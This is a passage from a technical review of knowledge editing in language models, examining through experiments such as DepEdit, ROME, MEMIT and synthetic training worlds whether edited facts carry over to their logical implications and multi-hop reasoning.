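The formula is also consistent with the DepEdit result, where almost no inferences succeeded despite a moderately high cosine. A training step raises the probability of every answer whose gradient points in a similar direction to the edit's, whether or not that answer follows logically. Qin and colleagues found cases where this favored a wrong answer. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar. When asked which language he speaks, the models also tended to answer "Syria", which had a higher gradient similarity to the edit than the right answer, "Arabic".

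The edit about Franklin's move could fail in the same way. Making "London" more probable as his city might also make "London" more probable as his country, and might raise its probability there by more than that of "UK". Li and colleagues measured the cosine only for the correct answer to the implication, so we can't tell from their 0.52 which answer gains more.

Qin and colleagues stress that the correlation of 0.85 does not establish a causal link. Their data points also form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and the distance between two clusters can produce a high correlation even when the relationship within each is weak.

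Gradient similarity appears less important in later studies. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it predicts changes to unedited facts, using five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The rank correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. A simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for the edited and unedited facts at one middle layer, reached 0.70 to 0.92. Qin and colleagues had found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. The difference may come from the scoring, because Baser and colleagues measured the size of any change, while Qin and colleagues measured whether an answer became more probable.

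In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how wanted and unwanted changes spread in GPT-J. For most of the five editing methods, wanted changes spread more often between two facts the more closely pretraining had tied them to the same weights. The link with unwanted changes was weaker, and the evidence is again correlational.

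### Training on implications

Li and colleagues then trained MEND on the implications themselves. The new version keeps MEND's usual training objective and adds a reward for the right answer to the implication:

*L*₍MEND-imp₎ = *L*₍MEND₎ − log *P*₍θ\*₎(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ),

where *θ*\* stands for the weights after the edit, and *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ for the implication's question and answer. To keep the number of edits from swamping the test, they used the reduced knowledge sets of six facts. The training and test sets shared the same rules but had different pairs of entities.

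The extra reward didn't help with changed implications. Ordinary MEND answered 10.8% of them correctly, and the new version answered 9.6%. In the establish phase, the new version did slightly better, with 14.0% correct compared with 12.6% for ordinary MEND.

This failure may have come more from how the editor was built than from implications as such. *PropMEND* also trains a MEND-style editor on questions about the consequences of an edit, but it edits more layers, including lower ones (MEND normally edits only the top three), and learns from every word of the new fact instead of the answer alone. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the share of right answers to consequence questions rose from 8.0% to 64.0%. In a smaller version of the editor, replacing the consequence questions used in training with paraphrases cut the score from 56.7% to 10.6%, so the training on consequences was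 essential.

The editor generalized poorly beyond the entities and relations it was trained on. *PropMEND* reached 34.7% with familiar relations but new entities, the closest match to the DepEdit test, and 17.7% when both were new. A much larger editor, trained on more than seven times as many examples, scored 98.5% on familiar material but only 17.8% when both were new. An editor can apparently learn how particular relations combine without learning how to draw conclusions in general.

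In another experiment, Li and colleagues put the premises in BART's prompt, mixed with unrelated facts, and trained it to answer the implication. This version answered 84.4% of the changed implications correctly, so even a model with 110 million weights can infer the conclusion from the premises when they are in its prompt.

The answer is usually one of the words in the prompt, which makes the task easier. BART may have learned only to pick out the name of a country when the question asks for a country. But it had to choose among several facts, and it did so for entity pairs it had not seen in training, so whatever it learned was general enough to give the rule's conclusion in new cases.

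### Applying the rule outside the model

If a model has the premises but does not combine them, a separate program can do so. Li and colleagues tried two procedures borrowed from traditional databases of facts and rules.

Forward chaining runs when a new fact arrives. After Franklin moves to London, the program looks up the rule, queries the model for London's country, and gets "UK". It then edits the model a second time so that Franklin's country is the UK. Backward chaining runs only when someone asks for Franklin's country. The program queries the model for his city, then for that city's country, and returns the second answer. In both cases the program applies the rule, and the model only supplies facts.

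| Method | Est.I | Upd.I | Cons.NI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 20.0 | 9.7 | 38.4 |
| Fine-tuning, forward chaining | – | 86.3 | 39.2 |
| Fine-tuning, backward chaining | 98.2 | 76.8 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT alone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 94.2 |
| MEMIT, forward chaining | – | 22.1 | 81.1 |
| MEMIT, backward chaining | 14.2 | 30.6 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning with backward chaining reached 98.2%, which confirms the earlier calculation that the fine-tuned model had both premises for 97.3% of implications or slightly more. The model could also produce those premises when asked. MEMIT's 14.2% is close to the 12% expected from its poor recall.

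Li and colleagues report that forward chaining improved fine-tuning's Upd.I by 85.6 points, to 86.28%, but that gain is wrong. Fine-tuning alone scored 9.70%, so the gain should be 76.6 points, which is still very large. The printed figure is 86.28 minus 0.68, which is MEMIT's baseline. All the other gains in the table are consistent with their own baselines, to within rounding.

Chaining also has drawbacks. Forward chaining makes more edits, each of which can damage other facts, and MEMIT's Cons.NI fell by 13 points. Backward chaining depends on two answers staying the same instead of one, and the same score fell by 31 points. Forward chaining also leaves Franklin's country in the model as a separately stored fact, so if he moves again, the program has to make another edit.

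The approach works on newer models too. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected rules from Wikidata and kept those that a language model judged to hold generally. One rule is that a person's mother is their father's spouse. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and changes Alice's mother to Mary. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised MEMIT's score on logically implied facts from 18.6% to 58.7%. The extra edits lowered its success on the original edits from 99.8% to 90.0%, but an improved version of MEMIT largely avoided that loss.

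Dong and colleagues also tested whether missing knowledge explained the poor scores without chaining, by keeping only the questions for which the model already had the intermediate facts. The improved MEMIT scored 19.5% on these, compared with 19.3% on the full set. Putting the intermediate facts in the prompt raised its score to 33.1%. So the newer and larger model also often failed to use facts it had.

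### Do language models fail to "internalize" rules?

Li and colleagues' broadest conclusion is that language models "do not internalize If-Then rules expressed in natural language". They base it on a variant of fine-tuning in which the model also learns to produce implications from their premises. This rule training made no difference to the scores.

| Model and training | Est.I | Upd.I | Cons.NI |
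|---|---|---|---|
| BART, facts only | 17.80 | 6.53 | 16.69 |
| BART, facts and rules | 17.84 | 6.57 | 18.40 |
| GPT-2 XL, facts only | 19.99 | 9.70 | 38.44 |
| GPT-2 XL, facts and rules | 19.99 | 9.70 | 38.44 |

The two GPT-2 XL rows are identical to two decimals, which is hard to believe of two models trained differently. DepEdit has 1,106 knowledge sets with 12 implications each, or 13,272 in all. If the test covered all of them, a score of 19.99% means 2,653 right answers, because one more or one fewer would round to a different figure. Both models would have to get exactly that many right and also match on the other two scores. It seems more likely that the rule training never took effect in the tested model, or that someone copied a row by mistake. The GPT-2 XL result can't be used as evidence about rule learning until a rerun resolves this.

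That leaves BART, whose rows do differ slightly, but its rule training differed from the test. During training, the premises were in the prompt and the model had to produce the conclusion. In the test, the prompt contained only the question, so the model first had to recall the premises from its weights. BART could have learned to apply the rule only to premises in the prompt, which would not have helped it in the test. Its 84.4% with the premises in the prompt suggests that it can learn to apply the rule that way.

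But better-matched training might not have been enough. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who is married to whom and where each spouse was born. For 450 of the couples, the training also included a question combining the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with a direct answer and neither fact stated in the prompt. The models then had to answer the same kind of question about 243 other couples, for whom they had learned only the separate facts.

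The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but their direct answers to the combined questions were no better than chance. They did well when they could write out the intermediate step. They also succeeded without writing it out if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, or if one was a real fact learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn against treating failures in such artificial set-ups as general limits on reasoning. DepEdit resembles their hardest case, since the model learns the premises as separate questions during fine-tuning and can't write out steps in the test.

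An experiment with a much smaller model suggests how this can happen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts and some of their combinations. The model learned to combine new pairs of facts, but only if the second fact had already served as a second step during training. When a fact had appeared only on its own, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers passed it to the output. A two-step question required the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they had not been trained to do for that fact.

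## Does a wrong conclusion show that the model never learned the rule?

Suppose Franklin has moved to London and the edited model still answers "USA" when asked for his country. The model may never have learned that people come from the country their city is in. But a model that has learned this rule can also get the answer wrong. It may be unable to recall one premise, or it may recall both but be unable to combine them without writing down the intermediate step. Or the edit may have changed its answer about Franklin's city without making the new city usable for anything else.

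A right answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have derived the conclusion, repeated it from its training text, or guessed a country that often appears near the other words in the question. A tester can separate these explanations by changing the test.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong because a premise is missing | Score only the implications for which the model recalls both premises | The score rises sharply |
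| Wrong because the model can't combine the premises unaided | Let the model write out its reasoning | The answer is now right |
| Wrong because the edit left the fact unusable | Ask the same kind of question about facts from pretraining | The model gets those right |
| Wrong because the model hasn't learned the rule | Put both premises in the prompt | The answer is still wrong |
| Right because the model recalled the conclusion | Use invented entities or held-out implications | The score falls |
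| Right because the model guessed | Score the implications for which a premise is missing | The model is right just as often |

### Scoring only the cases with both premises

Here are invented results for two editing methods, each tested on 100 implications that should change.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in all (Upd.I) | 30 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Both premises recalled | 90 | 30 |
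| Right answers with both premises | 27 of 90 (30%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Right answers with a premise missing | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |

Method A scores higher on Upd.I, but method B gives better evidence that a model can apply the rule. A's model is right no more often when it has both premises than when it doesn't, so there is no evidence that it uses them, although ten cases are too few to be sure. B's model usually lacks a premise, but when it has both, it usually reaches the right conclusion.

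Conditional scoring also changes how the results of a real experiment look. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits GPT-J with ROME and tests it on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take several facts to answer. In one example, the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the test question asks which country the world's tallest building is in. The model must already know the first premise, that the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building, and the edit supplies the second, that it is in Spain. The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume the model recalls the two premises independently and that all its right answers came from cases where it recalled both.

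| | Edit in layer 5 | Edit in layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First premise recalled | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| Second premise (edited) recalled | 79.7% | 28.1% |
| Two-step question right | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| Both premises recalled (estimate) | 59.7% | 21.7% |
| Two-step question right, given both premises (estimate) | 6.5% | 46% |

Both edits look like failures on the two-step scores alone. The estimates suggest that the layer 20 edit often doesn't carry over when the question is reworded, but that when it does, the model uses it about seven times as often as the other edit. This makes sense if the model looks up the second premise in its later layers.

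Missing premises rarely explain all of a model's wrong conclusions. In *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark that tests each step of a question separately, direct answers to the full question were only about 60% accurate even when the model got every step right. That figure may overstate how well the model draws conclusions from facts it knows, because the facts a model recalls best tend to be about well-known things, and its training text is more likely to have stated conclusions about those too.

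### Premises in the prompt and reasoning in writing

A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to premises in its prompt, as BART did for 84.4% of changed implications. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested whether three recent models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, could combine facts with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, all three correctly answered at least 94% of questions that needed up to three facts. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-fact questions, even though they knew every fact. So these models can follow a chain of relations, but much less reliably when the facts are stored in their weights.

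Failure is harder to interpret when the premises are in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. Each test had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. Only the largest ordinary transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models may not have learned that people born in the same year share a birth year, or they may have lost track of which sentence to follow.

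Written reasoning removes a different obstacle by letting the model take one step at a time. Once the model has written "Franklin is from London", it only has to answer a question about London, so it needs the rule only to decide what to look up. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on invented couples did well when they wrote out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they answered directly, so they must have known both the premises and the rule.

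### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

An edit can succeed by the usual measures and still not support inference. In the ROME experiments, the best single-layer edit to a first premise gave 92.5% recall of the edited fact and 90.8% recall of the other premise. Even if the two kinds of recall failure never fell on the same question, the model recalled both premises for 83.3% of the questions. It correctly answered only 28.3% of the two-step questions, which is at most 34% of those where it recalled both premises.

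One reason was that the new answer was too strong. After an edit that made the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, for example, a model might answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. When He and colleagues removed the edited intermediate answer from the possible outputs, the number of right answers rose from 85 to 121. In the unedited model, the same step raised it only from 121 to 125. The location of the edit also mattered. Copying the same fact into six layers raised average two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but it badly damaged other knowledge, lowering the score for neighbouring facts on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0%.

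Fine-tuning has a similar problem. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives the example of Lena Hart, who becomes a citizen of a new country. The fine-tuned model names the new country when asked directly, yet answers every two-step question as if she still belonged to the old one. According to the paper, fine-tuning teaches the model which word to say, but the next lookup needs the internal state the model has when it reads the new country's name. The paper's method, LEGIBLE, writes the fact so that the model produces that state. Versions of Qwen and Llama combined facts learned this way with other facts more often than they combined facts they already knew. The method also worked on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark.

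This is strong evidence that a failed implication doesn't always mean the model lacks the rule. LEGIBLE changes how the model stores a premise, which would hardly help if the model didn't know the rule for drawing conclusions from it.

Balesni and colleagues had suggested the same kind of mismatch in 2024, but another of their experiments shows that it isn't absolute. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct invented facts that mentioned real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked for facts about her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions. So fine-tuned facts can serve as premises, though not reliably. They couldn't explain why the model could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one but couldn't combine two invented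 facts.

### Right answers without a derivation

Counterfactual edits largely rule out recall from pretraining when an implication should change, but not when it should stay the same. They also don't help with tests of unedited models. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name and that country often occur together. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

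Invented entities rule out such shortcuts completely, but the model has to learn the facts by fine-tuning, which can leave them unusable. Another option is to combine real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written down. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, uses questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%.

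Part of the Gemini score came from adding filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. The filler contains no facts or rules, so the extra right answers must come from the additional computation it allows. Newer models go further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts GPT-6 Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps, including some rare facts, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The general claim that language models can't combine stored facts without writing out the steps is out of date, at least for facts from pretraining.

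### Learning a rule from examples

Held-out implications can show whether a model is able to learn a rule in its weights. The tester trains the model on facts and some of their implications, then asks for implications that the training data left out. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* did this in 2024 with an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, giving 40,000 atomic facts, and the training data included all of them. It also included a random sample of the facts that follow from chaining two atomic facts, both from the same 95% of the atomic facts, so the model never saw the other 5% used in an inference.

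In the main experiment, the training data contained 7.2 inferred facts for each atomic fact in the 95%. A small eight-layer transformer fitted this data after about 14,000 steps, and until then it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the held-out conclusions from the same atomic facts. Accuracy on these conclusions became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On conclusions from the other 5% of atomic facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

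The ratio of inferred to atomic facts, *φ*, determined how fast the model learned the rule. A model that memorises *A* atomic facts and all the training conclusions has to store

*A*(1 + *φ*)

facts, or 8.2*A* when *φ* is 7.2. A model that derives the conclusions needs at most 2*A*, because it keeps one copy of the facts in its lower layers for the first lookup and another in its upper layers for the second. Training penalises large weights, so it gradually favours the cheaper solution. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on held-out conclusions before it had finished fitting its training data. (That ratio leaves little to hold out. Each atomic fact can be followed by about 19 others, so training covered around 95% of the possible conclusions.) Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made no real difference.

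A DepEdit knowledge set has 12 implications for 24 specific facts, a ratio of only 0.5. Balesni and colleagues' training data on invented couples had the same ratio, with one combined question for every two facts. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for models trained from scratch, because pretrained models have already learned from other data, but neither experiment did much to encourage the model to derive answers rather than memorise them.

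The failure on the remaining 5% doesn't extend to every kind of rule. The same type of model learned to compare two entities' ages, even when it had never seen those ages used in a comparison. It can look up both ages at once in its lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts in its upper layers, as it does for chaining. When the lower and upper layers shared weights, the model eventually learned to chain the remaining facts too.

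Writing out the steps also helps. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained a model of the same size in a similar world to give the bridge entity before the answer. The model then answered almost perfectly, even on facts it had never combined in training.

Exposure also matters in ordinary language. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but correctly answered only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding pretraining text that combined such facts raised this to as much as 76% for people who appeared in that text, but left it at 1% or 2% for everyone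 else. Some of the 76% may be recall, because the added text had already combined facts about those people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

A different architecture can overcome this limit, at least for a while. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained several small models on two separate sets of invented entities, but combined facts in the training data for only one set. On questions about the other set, three existing designs never got more than 1.2% right. Zhang and Chen then built a model that runs the same layers twice and passes the bridge entity to the second run as an ordinary input word. When they trained it only to predict answers, its best versions were almost perfect.

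Among models trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, the most successful version reached an average peak of 78% and then declined. During the decline it could still recall both facts, but it made errors in the second lookup. So a model can lose its ability to apply a rule while keeping the premises.

### New facts in a model that has learned the rule

A knowledge edit is a harder test than held-out implications, because the fact itself is new. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with models whose layers share weights, in an invented world the same size as the 2024 one. These models had learned to chain even facts that training had never combined. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and the conclusions that follow from the old facts.

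The models could use a new fact as the first premise almost at once. When it was the second premise, they still found the right bridge entity but couldn't complete the inference without either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. In Franklin's case, such a model would draw the right conclusion if he moved to London, but not if London became part of another country.

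GPT-J showed a similar asymmetry in the ROME experiments. It answered 28.3% of two-step questions correctly when the layer-5 edit changed the first premise and 3.9% when it changed the second. Upd.I in DepEdit averages such cases together. Reporting them separately would show whether a low score means the model generally can't apply the rule or has a problem with one of the lookups.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* also found that a model can pass the held-out test without deriving the conclusions in two steps. In one training run, the researchers added conclusions that used the previously uncombined facts, but only as second premises. The model reached high accuracy on held-out conclusions late in training, which looked like grokking. However, it did not first recover the bridge entity in its middle layers, and after fine-tuning it memorised new facts but could not reason with them. Changing the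 facts after training, as the update phase does, can expose this false success.

### Facts in the wrong direction

In the reversal curse, the best-known failure to draw a simple conclusion, a model that has learned "A is the father of B" often can't say who B's father is. This could mean the model doesn't understand how "father" and "son" are related. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on text about invented groups of related people. Most of the text stated each relation in both forms, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but the text about the test groups gave only the first form.

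The models correctly answered over 95% of questions such as "Who is the son of A?", so they had learned the inverse rule. But they correctly answered at best about 50% of questions such as "Who is the father of B?", although the training text states that answer outright. The first question and its answer name A before B, as the training sentence does, while the second question and its answer reverse that order. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text described in both orders.

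The same experiments show that two tests of rule learning can give different results. With 2,000 training groups, the models applied the rule to people they had learned about but almost always failed when the prompt gave a premise about new people. With tens of thousands of groups, they completed over 95% of such prompts correctly. At 200,000 groups, the models knew the rule but lacked the premises. Their accuracy on the facts they had to remember fell below 5%, probably because they had too many names to memorise.

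Rules with two premises took more data. Accuracy on the rule that a father's father is a grandfather was near zero with 50,000 groups and 47.6% with 100,000, even though the prompt contained both premises.

The reversal curse also has a mathematical explanation. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on the forward statements leaves the weights needed for the reversed question at zero. Some training methods fix the reversed answers, but the model may still not have a single fact it can read in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained with two such methods and found signs that the models store the two directions as separate entries. If so, editing one entry could leave the other unchanged, as happened with ROME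 and the Space Needle.

Some reversed questions are unfair tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always give a valid conclusion. For example, "Franklin is from New York City" doesn't make "Franklin" the only right answer to "Who is from New York City?", which has millions of right answers.

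Direction also matters for some of DepEdit's rules. In the Sherlock Holmes example, the question starts from the story, but the premise starts from Holmes. A model may answer the premise question correctly and still be unable to retrieve the same fact in the reverse direction. Conditional scoring would count that model as knowing both premises unless the tester also asks for each premise in the direction the inference needs.

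## What happens when a model is trained from scratch on a world with known rules?

An experimenter who writes a model's training text knows every fact and rule in it, how often each appears, and which conclusions follow from the text but are not stated in it. The experimenter can therefore calculate what an edit should change instead of asking annotators what seems plausible. But the model learns a small artificial world and may not behave like one trained on ordinary language.

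Several of the experiments on held-out implications used this setup, mostly to test whether a model can learn a rule at all. The experiments below also edit the trained model and check what happens to the conclusions.

### A world built from Wikidata

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built a world in which they could calculate what should follow from an edit, partly because this is often unclear in ordinary language. The world contains 100,000 facts from Wikidata about 47,000 subjects, with ten relations arranged in five pairs. In each pair, the upstream relation affects which objects are likely for the downstream one.

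| Upstream relation | Downstream relation |
|---|---|
| educated at | occupation |
| place of birth | citizenship |
| position | sports team |
| sport | located in time zone |
| instance of | country |

Someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. An upstream fact is therefore like a premise and a downstream fact like an implication, except that the rule connecting them is probabilistic. Hase and colleagues paired relations that often occur together in Wikidata, which explains the odd link between sports and time zones.

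The training text is deliberately noisy and consists of bare sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". Each subject-relation pair appears in ten sentences, at least six of which give the same object, so there is a main answer to learn. Other sentences call a claim true or false, or combine claims using "and", "or" and "not". A transformer with 83 million weights went through the 204 million tokens of text about five times and could then recall over 90% of the facts.

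### Calculating the right answer

The correct answers come from a Bayesian model, which starts with prior probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. It gets the same text as the language model, plus a list of which relations depend on which.

Take an upstream relation with *K* possible objects, and let *θ*ₒ be the unknown probability of object *o* for a given subject. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1, which treats every possible set of probabilities *θ* as equally likely. If object *o* appears in *n*ₒ of *N* sentences, the probability of the data is proportional to the product of the terms *θ*ₒ^*n*ₒ. Multiplying this by the prior gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters 1 + *n*ₒ, and its average for object *o* is

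*p*(*o* | *s*, *r*) = (1 + *n*ₒ) / (*K* + *N*).

The prior thus has the same effect as one extra imaginary sentence for each possible object.

For a downstream relation, the Bayesian model sums over everything the upstream object might be:

*p*(*o*_d | *s*, *r*_d) = Σ *p*(*o*_d | *r*_d, *r*_u, *o*_u) *p*(*o*_u | *s*, *r*_u),

where the subscripts u and d stand for upstream and downstream, and the sum runs over the upstream objects *o*_u. The first factor comes from counting, for example, the occupations of everyone who went to a particular school. Because the text can disagree about where a person studied, these counts are fractional. If 80% of the sentences about someone's education name Harvard and 20% name Yale, each mention of that person's occupation adds 0.8 to the count for Harvard and 0.2 to the count for Yale.

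Here is an invented example with two schools and two occupations. Eight of the ten sentences about Green's education name a school of architecture, and two name a law school. The probability that he went to the school of architecture is then (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the law school. Suppose the counts for everyone else give these probabilities:

| | Architect | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
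| School of architecture | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Law school | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Before the edit, the probability that Green is an architect is

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.725.

Now an edit sends him to the law school. The Bayesian model treats the edit as a number of additional sentences, and in the reported results this is the smallest number that raises the new fact's probability to at least 0.95. Green needs 168 of them, since (1 + 2 + 168) / (2 + 10 + 168) = 0.95. If the table of occupations stays the same, the probability that he is an architect falls to

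0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235.

The most likely occupation is now lawyer, with a probability of 0.765. An ideal edit would make the language model answer "lawyer" with about the same probability.

### The edit worked, but its consequences did not follow

Hase and colleagues edited their model with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adds a small change to chosen weight matrices. They limited the change to rank one, which makes the method very similar to ROME. Half of the edits confirmed the main answer in the training text, and half contradicted it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's most probable answer. The last two columns cover only edits that should change the downstream answer.

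| Question | All edits, before | All edits, after | Downstream answer changes, before | Downstream answer changes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Same subject, other relation | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| Other subject, same relation | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Other subject, other relation | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

Every edit succeeded, and facts about other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed a downstream answer, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. One edit moved Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. The fall in accuracy from 97% to 1% is what we would expect if the model kept giving its old answers.

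The average over all edits hides most of this failure. If accuracy stayed at about 92% where the downstream answer should not have changed, a fall to 76% overall means that only about 18% of the tests required a change. With so few of these tests, a method that never updated any conclusion would still have had a passable average score.

The language model's probabilities were no better than its answers. For downstream facts that should have changed, their average gap from the Bayesian probabilities grew from 0.34 to 0.59 after editing. The gap was already large before editing, perhaps partly because of the prior. If there were 100 possible schools instead of two, and eight of ten sentences named the school of architecture, its Bayesian probability would be only 9/110, or 8%, while a language model trained on the same sentences would learn to give it about 80%. Accuracy is the safer score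 here because the prior never changes which school is most probable.

Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities were logically consistent. Let A be the edited claim and B another claim picked at random. The table gives the average error for each equation over all edits.

| What should hold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the object = probability that "A is true" | 0.40 | 0.52 |
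| P(A) = 1 − P(not A) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

(Probability theory requires the last two equations only if A and B are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for a random B.)

The errors were large before any edit, so the model had evidently never learned what "not", "and" and "or" mean, and there was little understanding for an edit to damage. The first row is more informative. The edit made "San Salvador University" a very probable way to complete the sentence about Coates's education, but the model still did not rate the completed sentence as true, although calling it true is the nearest restatement of the fact.

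### Had the model learned the dependency?

The training text stated the downstream facts outright, ten sentences for each, so the model may have memorised Green's occupation instead of working it out from his school. The 1% therefore does not show that the model had learned how education affects occupation and then failed to apply it. Hase and colleagues could have checked whether the model had learned this rule by holding out some people's occupations from the training text and asking for them before the edit.

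The Bayesian model also has an advantage over the language model because it is given the rule that occupation depends only on education. It therefore uses the sentences about Green's occupation only as evidence about what graduates of his school do. That is correct in this world, where each such sentence is a fresh draw from the occupations typical of the school. But a reader who did not know how the text was generated might reasonably conclude from the same sentences that Green is an architect wherever he studied. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known causal structure, and that a larger language model might do better.

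### Updating by self-training

An earlier experiment that updated models differently had a more encouraging result. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, invented a language whose sentences only say that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. The main rule is transitivity: if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. Fifteen simulated authors, each with a consistent ordering that partly conflicted with the others, wrote 100,000 short texts. Betz and Richardson generated 60 such collections and trained a T5 model, a type of transformer that turns one text into another, on each. They measured a model's degree of belief by the probability it gave to "before" as the missing word in a sentence.

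The trained models contradicted themselves, and some violated transitivity in over 15% of the tests. An earlier study with the same language, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, explains why. A model learns each sentence separately, according to how many authors assert it, and the majority view can be inconsistent even when every author is consistent. Suppose three authors have the orderings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Two put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and two put *c* before *a*, so the majority view violates transitivity.

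Betz and Richardson then had the models generate texts from their strongest beliefs and trained them on those texts, which reduced the violations. Finally, they introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. When they included it in the prompts for further self-training, the models adopted it and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with little loss of consistency. When they trained the models on the new statement alone, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning, the models became badly inconsistent.

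Betz and Richardson used a more lenient standard than Hase and colleagues' answer key. They compared each model with its own earlier beliefs, so a model could do well by updating consistently from beliefs that were wrong. The models also fell well short of ideal updating, and similar runs sometimes had very different results. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of training suggests that one update on a new fact alone is not enough, and that a model may have to work through the fact's consequences.

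### A world of three rings

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided the memorisation problem by first checking that their model could draw conclusions it had never seen. Their world places the same 2,048 numbered entities on three rings, in a different random order on each. Each ring has eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction, which gives 24 relations and 49,152 basic facts.

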